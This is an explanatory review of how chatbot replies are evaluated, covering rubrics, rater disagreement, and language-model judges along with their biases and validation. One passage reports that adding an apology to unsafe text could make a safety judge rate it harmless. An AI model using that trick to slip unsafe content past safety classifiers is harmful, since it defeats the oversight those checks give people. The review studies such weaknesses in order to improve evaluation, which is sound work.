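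The improvement would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs likely to mislead judges who rely on general impressions. Still, their result is compatible with the lawyers' result. A rubric works well when the request makes clear what a good response must do, such as ask for a missing interest rate. It works less well when quality depends on how well many small choices fit together, as in legal writing and probably in consoling someone.

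A list of criteria can also leave two responses tied. In one of the pairs from Zhang and colleagues, both responses gave advice on drinking water and met every criterion, so the judge invented another criterion to pick a winner. Meeting more criteria also doesn't make a response correct. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test of long expert answers by Ruan and colleagues, in which models covered over two-thirds of the checklist items on average. Coverage was only weakly related to accuracy, so a wrong answer could look expert.

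Researchers can check a list of criteria by also asking the same experts which response they prefer overall. For each of 7,034 medical questions in *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose between two responses, and physicians also revised a rubric. If the preferred response regularly scores lower on the criteria, either the list is missing something or the experts are responding to something they wouldn't defend, such as length. The experts' reasons for their preferences can help researchers tell which.

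### Who decides the weights

In the job-rejection example, the first reply wins because the second loses six points for an unfounded assumption. If the deduction were two points, the second reply would win by 10 points to 8, and at four they would tie. Raters could agree on every yes-or-no question and still disagree about which reply is better, because they value comfort, advice and accuracy differently. The rubric's author settles that disagreement by setting the points before anyone reads a reply. *GAPS* (2025) similarly objects that HealthBench weights its criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another.

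Giving every criterion the same weight is still a decision about how much each one matters. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Criteria Matter* how, under equal weights, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong can beat a correct one by adding a heading and a friendly closing. In their method, a language model compares every pair of criteria and judges which matters more, and these judgments are turned into weights. If the judgments contradict one another, the model reconsiders them.

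The researchers tested equal weights and eight other methods on six sets of human or reference preferences. Their method picked the preferred response most often on every set, but it beat equal weights by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. They also chose some settings separately for each set, which may have inflated the gains. The precise weights therefore seem to matter less for these preferences than the choice of criteria. The weights can still decide which of two good replies ranks higher when their scores are close, and a single set of weights can't represent users who want different things.

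A total score also lets good qualities make up for a fault that should be disqualifying. Zhang and colleagues tested model judges that, in several cases, flagged a response for breaking an essential requirement but still selected it for its better explanation. A rubric can prevent this by making some criteria mandatory, whatever points a response earns elsewhere. For example, a reply with a dangerous drug dose would fail however kind it was. Someone still has to decide which faults are disqualifying, but people are more likely to agree on a few serious faults than on the value of every small merit.

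ABC-Eval reports each behaviour separately, so it doesn't have to weight them. A developer can then see that a chatbot rarely contradicts itself but often ignores the user, and work on the second problem. Anyone choosing between that chatbot and one with the opposite faults still has to decide which fault matters more.

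## The case for reporting disagreement instead of averaging it away

Whoever writes a rubric decides in advance how much comfort, advice and accuracy count. Some researchers think nobody should decide this for everyone, because people can want different things from a conversation without any of them being wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who has argued with her boyfriend and says she is going to bed. The chatbot tells her to sleep and not to think about it too much, because things will sort themselves out. One expert found this reply too brief to comfort her, while another thought it rightly respected her wish to be alone.

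Suppose the first expert gives the reply a 2 out of 5 and the second gives it a 4. The average is 3, a score neither expert gave. A reply that both experts rated 3 would get the same average.

### From one correct label to many

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces this view through more than 110 works on how people label text. Many older methods build on Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which assumes that every item has a single true label and that raters report it with some errors. The method estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together, and it treats any disagreement as a sign that some raters are unreliable.

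Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected this assumption. They asked crowdworkers how two terms in a medical sentence were related, for example whether one treats or causes the other. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that said people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. The second sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, and the workers' disagreement showed that it was unclear. Aroyo and Welty concluded that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They also found that more detailed instructions increased agreement without improving the labels, because the instructions forced workers into choices they might not believe in.

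Disagreement over a vague medical sentence differs from disagreement over a reply that some people like and others don't, but later researchers extended the argument to matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is offensive. According to Xu and Jurgens, newer methods increasingly predict how particular people or groups would answer, or how the answers would spread, instead of predicting one correct label. Even so, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and criticised the field for still treating disagreement as technical noise.

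### Errors and differences of opinion

Even people who want to preserve disagreement don't want to preserve mistakes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call disagreement noise if it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or slips, and signal if it comes from raters' beliefs and experience. They expect different amounts of each in three kinds of task:

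- Some tasks ask for something anyone can observe, such as the number of words in a document. There is one right answer, and disagreement means someone got it wrong.
- Others ask raters to recognise something that instructions can define fairly well, such as the object in a photograph. Some reasonable disagreement remains, because some pictures really are ambiguous.
- The rest require raters to draw on their own values and experience, for instance to decide whether a remark is sexist. Reasonable people will give different answers.

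An overall score for a chatbot's reply mixes judgments that can be checked with judgments that depend on the rater's preferences. For example, one reply to "Didn't get the job" assumes an interview that the user never mentioned. A rater can check that against the user's message, so a rater who misses it has made an error. Whether the same reply is pushy depends on what the rater would want to hear.

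Kraus and Kroll recommend reducing noise with practice rounds, short tasks, attention checks and a small pilot study. If clearer instructions make a disagreement disappear in the pilot, it was probably noise. They also warn against defining everything in advance. They describe a UCLA project whose researchers worked hard to get raters to agree about violence on television. The raters did agree, but the resulting categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* alongside the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

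### Where raters disagree

If taste causes much of the disagreement, raters should agree more about whether a reply is relevant than about whether it is interesting. CRSArena-Eval, the dataset from *FACE* (Joko and Hasibi, 2025), can be used to test this. In it, 109 crowdworkers made 20,962 judgements of 467 conversations between people and nine systems that recommend things such as films.

| What raters judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
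|---|---|
| Whether a reply is relevant | 0.61 |
| Overall impression of the assistant | 0.57 |
| Whether the assistant understands the request | 0.50 |
| Whether the user finally accepts a suggestion | 0.48 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | 0.38 |
| Whether a suitable suggestion comes within three exchanges | 0.29 |
| Whether the assistant tries to interest the user in something new | 0.23 |

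Relevance and interestingness fit the prediction, and raters also agreed more on relevance than on interestingness in an older dataset that Joko and Hasibi use for comparison (0.53 and 0.21). Other rows don't fit. Raters agreed much less on whether a suitable suggestion came within three exchanges, which sounds like a matter of fact, than on their overall impression, which should be more personal. Perhaps they were unsure what would have suited the user. Alpha also depends on how the scores are spread, as the earlier kappa example showed, so we can't conclude from a low value alone that a question is a matter of taste.

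Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked more directly for the causes of disagreement. They used two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of replies. Raters preferred different replies in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten types. The table shows four of the most common. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several causes.

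| Likely cause | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply was 356 words long and the other 53, and people might reasonably prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. But they relied on their own interpretation to identify the causes, and up to a quarter of the disagreements involved errors in the replies. In those cases, some raters may have preferred a false answer only because they missed the error.

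Experts disagree too, and they may not be able to explain their standards. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a small language model to reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. Adding each expert's stated criteria to information about their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may make their scoring look more orderly than it was.

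The model matched the experts' scores about a third of the time for technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time for competitive advantage, need and innovativeness. Lin, Hirota and colleagues attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and values needed to judge the last three. The scores are weak evidence for that explanation. For innovativeness, the model matched the experts only 4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with 20 or fewer points, so it was probably scoring consistently too high or too low. Market size also requires outside knowledge, as the researchers say, yet it was among the easier qualities to predict.

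Their follow-up complicates the case for treating disagreement as a difference in values. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact figure means little. But if an expert's own score can easily move by a point, a one-point gap between two experts doesn't show that they have different standards.

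### GrowLoop

Lin and colleagues built GrowLoop, a system for evaluating open-ended conversation, around the distinction between error and legitimate disagreement. Their three experts agreed unanimously on only half of the replies. On the rest, they disagreed about style, the user's mood or how far a reply should go beyond what the user asked. For example, when a user excited about a new flat wondered whether to buy plants, the chatbot suggested checking the balcony's light and wind first. One expert thought this dampened the mood, while another found it considerate.

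GrowLoop therefore applies two standards. If all three experts gave a reply the same score, it belongs to the "consensus zone", and GrowLoop's model judge should give it that score too. All other replies belong to the "divergence zone", where the judge's score only has to be reasonable. Lin and colleagues don't require the judge to reproduce the spread of the experts' scores, because a sensible opinion might be one that none of the three held.

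The judge follows a rubric that language models write and revise. They start from 50 conversations with four replies each, choosing only conversations where the experts agreed about all four. The procedure has four steps:

1. The models look for reasons why the experts preferred some replies, and write one list of fatal faults and another of qualities to score from 1 to 5.
2. A model judge scores the 200 replies using these lists.
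3. The models compare its scores with the experts' and look for recurring causes of any mismatches.
4. They revise the rubric, keeping a change only if it also fixes other mismatches of the same kind, and repeat the process until agreement is high enough.

In one of the 50 conversations, a user repeatedly told the chatbot to stop talking. It replied that it understood and would quietly keep the user company. The experts found this reply mediocre, but the judge rated it good because it was on topic. Under the revised rubric, the judge instead checked whether the user had requested what the reply offered. The judge then agreed with the experts and also scored a similar new conversation correctly.

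With the final rubric, the judge's score matched the experts' on 86.0% of the 200 replies, but the models had revised the rubric to fit those replies, so this wasn't an independent test. For a fairer test, Lin and colleagues took 355 new pairs of replies from the consensus zone and checked whether GrowLoop picked the same winner as the experts, or called a tie where the experts had scored both replies equally. It matched the experts on 78% of pairs, compared with 58% for the best of nine other methods. When they left out the experts' ties and gave half credit to a method that called a tie, GrowLoop led by only 87% to 85%, so much of its advantage came from recognising pairs that the experts had scored equally.

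GrowLoop's developers ran all of these tests themselves. GrowLoop had also generated the new conversations with the same rubric as a guide, so those conversations may have suited it better than ordinary ones would. Amap has published only excerpts of the rubric, which makes the results hard for outsiders to repeat.

The division into zones is also less certain than it looks, because three experts can agree by luck. If 20% of all experts would reject the majority's score on every reply, three experts picked at random would still be unanimous slightly more than half the time, about as often as the three in this study. The share who would dissent surely varies from reply to reply, but a larger panel would probably disagree about some of the replies in the consensus zone.

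### What to report instead of an average

The simplest alternative to an average is to report how many raters gave each score, broken down by what the raters wanted. If 100 people score two chatbots from 1 to 5, and 60 want advice and 40 want comfort, the report would show each chatbot's score counts separately for the two groups.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 5 | 10 | 60 |
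| Scores of 4 | 80 | 10 |
| Scores of 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Scores of 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Average score | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Average among those who want advice | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Average among those who want comfort | 4.0 | 2.5 |

A and B have the same average score, but almost everyone finds A fairly good, while B delights people who want advice and disappoints most people who want comfort. A looks like the safer choice for a general chatbot, and B might be better for a careers service.

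The spread of scores alone doesn't show that people disagree. If each person had rated a different reply, B's low scores could mean that 30% of its replies were bad. To tell the difference, researchers need several people to rate the same reply, and three are too few. If 30% of people would dislike a reply, a panel of three has a 34% chance of including none of them. With 15 raters, the chance is about 0.5%. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers stopped changing much at 15 to 20 workers per sentence, though they expected the number to vary between subject areas. Fifteen raters per reply would cost five times as much as three.

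Researchers also have to choose which groups to report. Age, gender and politics can affect how people judge offensive language, but Xu and Jurgens warn that such traits don't consistently explain disagreement on other tasks. They also warn that a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. Asking raters what they would want from a reply would probably explain more of the disagreement, and it would require less personal information.

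Averaging also affects how developers train chatbots. Many use a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to predict which replies people will prefer. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. A chatbot trained with such a model learns to satisfy only one side. They then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply, and these were better at identifying which pairs of replies raters had disagreed about.

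### Developers still have to choose

A company has to choose which chatbot to release, and the case study by Kraus and Kroll shows how such a choice can lead back to averaging. A technology company was choosing between two filters that block controversial questions before they reach a chatbot. The researchers took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and asked 80 people resembling the intended users whether each one called for an opinion or a value judgement. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21. Kraus and Kroll then averaged the answers for each question, found that most averages leaned towards yes, and recommended the stricter filter.

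Supporters can reply that a distribution helps developers make the choice, even though it doesn't determine it. A company might decide in advance to reject any chatbot that more than 10% of raters score 1 or 2. In the example above, A would pass and B would fail, although their averages are the same. The company could also have the chatbot ask whether the user wants advice, which would avoid some of the disagreement. The reply seems good when chatbots divide people differently, but comparing averages loses little when they divide people in much the same way.

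### Careless raters can look like dissenters

Anyone who keeps unusual answers will also keep some that raters gave without thinking. To deal with this, Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody looks careless just for getting a difficult batch. They then compare each worker with the crowd and with every other worker, and flag those who regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else either. They report that these measures are more than 90% effective.

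Judging workers by how often they agree with one another can still penalize a sincere person with a rare opinion and reward several careless workers who always pick the first option. Joko and Hasibi instead used hidden test questions and excluded workers who matched the experts' answers less than 30% of the time. That is fair if the questions have clear answers, but testing workers on what is interesting could exclude people for their taste.

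Asking people to rate some replies again would help distinguish real preferences, which people should usually repeat, from random clicking. But even careful raters sometimes change their answers. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Researchers would also need hidden questions, because someone who gives every reply a 5 will be consistent. Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that the disagreement in existing datasets may mix different perspectives with confusion and fatigue.

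### Who decides what is reasonable?

GrowLoop's rule for the divergence zone is harder to defend. Lin and colleagues support it with two examples. In the first, a user says life is exhausting and they feel useless, and the chatbot casually suggests drinking some water, listening to music or continuing to complain. The experts gave the reply 0, 1 and 2, every score on their scale. GrowLoop's judge gave it a 2, but any score would have fallen within the experts' range.

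In the second example, a user with abnormal liver results asks whether to go back to hospital. The chatbot says there is no need yet and suggests healthier habits and another test in a month or two. The experts gave this reply 2, 2 and 1, but the judge gave it 0 for discouraging the user from seeing a doctor. Lin and colleagues present this as a fault that the experts overlooked. They may be right, but if scores within the experts' range are treated as reasonable and scores outside it as insights, no score can be evidence that the judge is wrong.

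In a better test, other experts would decide which scores are defensible before seeing the judge's. Researchers could also ask the original raters to mark every score they would accept, not just their favorite. Two people who prefer different replies to "Didn't get the job" might each accept the other's choice, and making them pick only one would exaggerate their disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, found that the model judges that performed best when raters had to pick a single answer could be among the worst once the researchers allowed for several correct ones.

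## The case for using language models as judges

Every method so far takes people's time. In the earlier example of a very rare fault, labelling 47,100 replies took about 795 hours per chatbot. A model judge can read the same replies much faster and usually more cheaply. It follows the same instructions for every reply, and other researchers can run the same model again, although its choice between two close responses may change from run to run. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model can explain each verdict.

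### How a model judge works

Most model judges are ordinary chatbots given instructions for judging. Zheng and colleagues describe three versions, in which the judge scores a single response, compares two responses and picks a winner or declares a tie, or grades a response using a correct answer as a reference.

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical scoring prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial evaluator and lists ten qualities with a short description of each, such as whether the chatbot avoids unnecessary repetition. The model must consider only the chatbot's messages, score each quality from 1 to 5, and return nothing but the scores.

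Small changes to a judge's prompt can affect its scores. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, first asked a judge for 11 scores at once, then switched to a separate session for each because the scores rose and fell together too closely. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, found that showing a judge different parts of a conversation changed its match with human scores slightly more than switching models did. Other researchers train models specifically for judging, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including JudgeLM and Prometheus.

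### MT-Bench

Much of the early support for model judges came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare them in pairs. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The table shows how often two judges agreed about answers to the initial questions.

| | Counting ties | Leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
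| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two judges guessing | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with one another, but that doesn't show it is a better judge than a person. Suppose each person independently disagrees with the majority 10% of the time. Two people then agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with each of them 90% of the time. GPT-4's four-point lead in agreement is also small enough to be due to chance.

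The result depends heavily on which models the judges compared. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions. As the gap between two models narrowed, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from nearly 100% to about 70%, even with ties left out. The lower figure is the better guide to comparisons between good chatbots, though today's judges are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023.

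When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better, but it could equally mean that people are easily swayed by a fluent explanation.

### Four assumptions about model judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted model judges before establishing what the judges measure. They examine four common assumptions: that models can stand in for people, that they are capable judges, that their use can safely expand, and that they save money.

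Researchers usually defend the first assumption by showing that a judge's scores match human scores. But if the human scores are a poor measure of quality, matching them is weak evidence that the judge measures quality well. Suppose most raters overlook that the second reply to "Didn't get the job" assumes an interview the user never mentioned. A judge that catches this mistake will look less accurate than one that misses it. Agreement will also be high if people and the judge both favour longer or more confident replies.

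Researchers don't always give model judges and human raters the same task. Chehbouni and colleagues examine how three papers used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored fluency from 1 to 5. The three later papers had model judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and only one of the papers used the original definition of fluency.

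The evidence against the second assumption includes studies in which models replaced the given criteria with their own interpretations or mixed up fluency and relevance. Superficial changes can also mislead the models. In one study that Chehbouni and colleagues cite, adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety judge classify it as harmless.

Wider use of judges creates another problem because developers also use them to train chatbots. A chatbot trained on one model's preferences may score well with a related judge only because the two share a style. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that model judges are generally cheaper than people, but they want researchers to consider effects such as crowdworkers' lost income and energy use. Those effects matter, but they aren't evidence that a judge's scores are wrong.

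The objection to checking model judges against human scores also applies to human raters, since researchers often validate one group of raters by comparing it with another. Better tests either use responses whose relative quality is known or examine where model judges and people disagree.

### A judge that gave model-written stories full marks

Tutone and colleagues compared how a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 115 human volunteers judged 200 short stories. Reddit users wrote half of the stories, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 each. The volunteers and the judge scored stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, with the authorship hidden.

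People saw little difference between the two groups. They scored the models' stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), whereas the judge scored them significantly higher on all 11 qualities. On six of those qualities, including originality and overall creativity, the judge gave every model-written story a 5.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
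|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

On fluency and novelty, the judge's preference was much stronger than people's. On overall creativity, its gap of 0.10 points was about the same as people's, but it had scored human stories so high that a larger gap was impossible. The same ceiling effect makes the judge useless for ranking the five models on those six qualities.

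Tutone and colleagues call the preference a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so the judge may have favoured a style that many language models share. Translation also weakens the comparison with people. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, and 91% of the volunteers, who could read in English or Italian, were native Italian speakers. Some of them probably read the human stories in a language model's wording, which could have hidden differences that the judge detected.

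The judge was also poor at ranking the human-written stories. The rank correlation between its scores and people's was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and close to zero for surprise, at 0.01. Noise in the human scores must explain some of this, because each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. The study used one judge, an open-weight model from 2024, so it can't show how common the problem is among current judges.

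### Planting errors in good answers

Researchers can test a judge without relying on human preferences by making a response worse in a known way and checking whether its score falls. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) did this with correct answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google. For each answer, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase and then four versions with more and more errors, all of them fluent. In one example, the first changed version moves the date of the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The next also changes the year to 1781, and by the last version the colonies are breaking away from Spain.

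Six open-weight judges scored the answers with the correct answer provided. A rank correlation of −1 between errors and scores would mean that a judge always gave lower scores to versions with more errors. The judges' correlations ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, which corresponds to ordering about 85% to 93% of pairs of versions correctly, leaving ties aside. Prometheus had the weakest correlation, although its developers trained it to evaluate other models.

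A more mechanical method, which uses a language model to break an answer into separate claims and then checks each one against the correct answer, did better. Three versions reached correlations between −0.94 and −0.96. This supports the argument for narrow questions, because checking claims one by one worked better than asking for an overall score. But the comparison may overstate the method's advantage, since the researchers had created the bad answers by changing individual facts.

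Even these fairly small judges usually noticed that answers were getting worse, which is more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion that model judges are less reliable. But they were given the correct answer, which nobody can supply for most open-ended conversation. Earlier judges did badly without one. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses pairs of answers to difficult questions, where one answer is objectively correct. After writing its own answer, a GPT-4o judge picked the correct one only 56.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Current models solve far harder problems, so they should do much better on questions like these, but it is less clear how much that helps them judge a reply to someone who has lost a job.

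### Where people disagree, judges disagree too

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes a strong case for model judges without assuming that human answers are correct. It uses one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers and 13 language models answered each question for 100 texts, using the same written instructions.

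On the seven questions where the researchers agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. For the 12 models other than the oldest, average alpha with the researchers ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven questions, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than recent models did.

The models also disagreed more on texts that divided the researchers. On the first seven questions, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 7.5% of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25% of the time when the researchers were split. For one question with vague instructions, clearer rules raised agreement among the researchers from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models improved to between 0.54 and 0.64, though two small ones got worse.

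Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. That seems right for texts on which careful people disagree. But people and models could make the same mistake, which this design would count as agreement. Deciding whether a text mentions taxes is also quite different from deciding whether a reply is tactful.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in conversation. Professional writers wrote dialogues about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or planning a trip. At each turn, language models wrote alternatives to the writer's next message. Five people then judged how closely each alternative matched the original in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation.

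The researchers grouped the replies by how many of the five people had given the most common answer, and measured how well model judges agreed with that answer. For a judge that answered yes or no, agreement was 0.755 when two people had given the most common answer, 0.80 when three or four had, and 0.93 when all five had. For a judge that scored from 1 to 5, agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.63. Some of this rise probably comes from easy cases, because people agreed most about the random replies and close paraphrases that the researchers had added as checks.

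In the study's main comparison, the best model judge's content scores had a correlation of 0.40 with people's, while a simple measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58. This is weaker evidence against model judges than it appears, because people were scoring how closely a reply matched the writer's message, which is what the similarity measure calculates. A good reply that took the conversation in a different direction would score badly both with people and on the similarity measure.

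### Scoring ten qualities of a conversation

DSTC-12, a 2025 research competition, was the most direct test of automatic scoring for open-ended conversation. Students talked to six chatbots about things like finding a flat or a problem that was bothering them, then scored the conversations for qualities including empathy, trust and curiosity. Competitors built programs to predict those scores for 120 conversations. The organisers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

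The best entry was the organisers' own baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the ten-quality prompt described above. Its rank correlation with the students' scores averaged 0.168, but that average treated negative correlations as positive. Counting the three negative ones as negative lowers it to about 0.12.

The baseline's correlations were 0.39 for avoiding repetition, 0.38 for the overall conversation, and about 0.23 for both relevance and curiosity. The other six were between −0.11 and 0.10, which makes them hard to distinguish from zero with 120 conversations.

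The students' scores were an imperfect target. Only one person scored each conversation, and Elizabeth and colleagues, who entered the competition, point out that several qualities used different scales in the training and test data. Noise in a single person's score limits how well any program can predict it. If a single score were as unreliable as in the earlier comparison of students and crowdworkers, where alpha for overall quality was 0.23, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. The baseline's 0.38 for overall quality would then be fairly good, though noise is a less convincing explanation for its 0.06 on empathy.

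Noise also can't easily explain why every automatic method rated the Mistral chatbot highly when people ranked it much lower. Mendonça and colleagues call this finding strange but don't explain it. The size limit on judges excluded the strongest models of the time, which might have avoided the mistake.

### Making judges more trustworthy

Supporters of model judges have practical answers to many of these problems. The simplest addresses position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of whether it comes first or second. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. This removed the advantage of position but turned about a third of those close comparisons into ties.

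Swapping the order of two responses doesn't help if a judge prefers the longer one wherever it appears. In another test, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in only 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred it in 91%. Choosing a stronger judge can greatly reduce this bias.

Another proposal, from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), is to use a panel of different models. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. The results for Mistral, and Llama's high scores for other companies' stories, suggest that models share some mistakes.

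Rubrics can help too, as the earlier results with human-written criteria showed. But instructions that work for people don't always suit models. Subasic and colleagues got worse results when they gave model judges the human raters' instructions than when they wrote separate prompts.

Researchers still need to check judges against people, preferably experts where expertise matters, because judges can side with crowdworkers over experts. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people first label a small random sample and then review texts on which several models disagree. The random sample is essential because people would otherwise never see the cases where all the models make the same mistake.

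A judge can also screen for rare faults and leave the final decision to people. Suppose it catches every real fault but also wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If one chatbot has the fault in 0.05% of replies and another in 0.1%, the judge will flag about 1.05% and 1.10%. Telling the chatbots apart by these rates alone would take about 680,000 replies per chatbot, compared with 47,100 if every flag were correct. But if people check the flagged replies, 47,100 is enough, and they need to read only about 500 of them per chatbot. That takes roughly eight hours, instead of 795 to read them all.

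Screening replies with a judge saves time only if the judge catches nearly all the real faults, since nobody reads the replies it passes. Researchers can estimate how many faults it misses by adding faults to some good replies, as Gharsallah and colleagues did, and counting how many of those replies the judge flags.

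## Whether raters notice the faults in fluent text

Researchers can test human raters the way they test model judges, by planting faults in good replies and seeing who notices. If most raters miss faults such as the assumed interview in the second reply to "Didn't get the job", every method that relies on a person's overall verdict is less reliable, and the case for specific checks is stronger. If raters do notice, their scores and choices already reflect the fault, and behaviour labels mainly help explain the result.

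Raters may also notice a fault and forgive it. Few experiments separate this from missing the fault, although the two call for different remedies.

### Early signs that raters look at style

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowdworkers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Workers shown text from GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time. Those shown text from its larger successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. They still called about half of their answers definite.

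The researchers sorted the reasons given in 150 of the GPT-3 group's explanations. Form, such as spelling or tone, accounted for 47% of the reasons and content for 25%. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same features. For example, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others took them as a sign of a machine.

Brief training helped little. Clark and colleagues trained new workers to tell human from machine text in one of three ways. Accuracy was 52% with written advice, 55% with three practice passages and explained answers, and 53% with practice pairs of human and machine text. Only the practice passages made a significant difference. They changed what workers looked at much more than they improved accuracy, doubling the share of workers' reasons that concerned content to 50%.

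Raters can fail to identify the writer without missing any faults. If GPT-3's recipes were as good as people's, even a careful reader might do no better than chance at telling them apart. The workers' reasons are better evidence of whether raters notice faults, because many of them were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes, which fluent text rarely contains.

### Errors in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked at faults directly. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A separate group marked each text yes or no for ten kinds of error:

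- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting beyond a chatbot's limits, for instance by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring formatting or length requirements
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, and four of the rarest types had no measurable effect.

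This doesn't prove that the first group overlooked factual errors. The estimate depends on the second group's marks, and those workers agreed with each other less about factual errors than about refusals (agreement coefficients of 0.64 and 0.94). If some marks are wrong, factual errors will seem to matter less than they do.

The second group also had trouble judging each type of error separately. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a response written for a different request, the workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though being off topic doesn't make a response false. The researchers suspect that workers formed a general impression first and then marked errors to fit it.

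A second experiment tested whether a confident tone hides errors. The three researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 new responses, and the researchers checked 300 themselves. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
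|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
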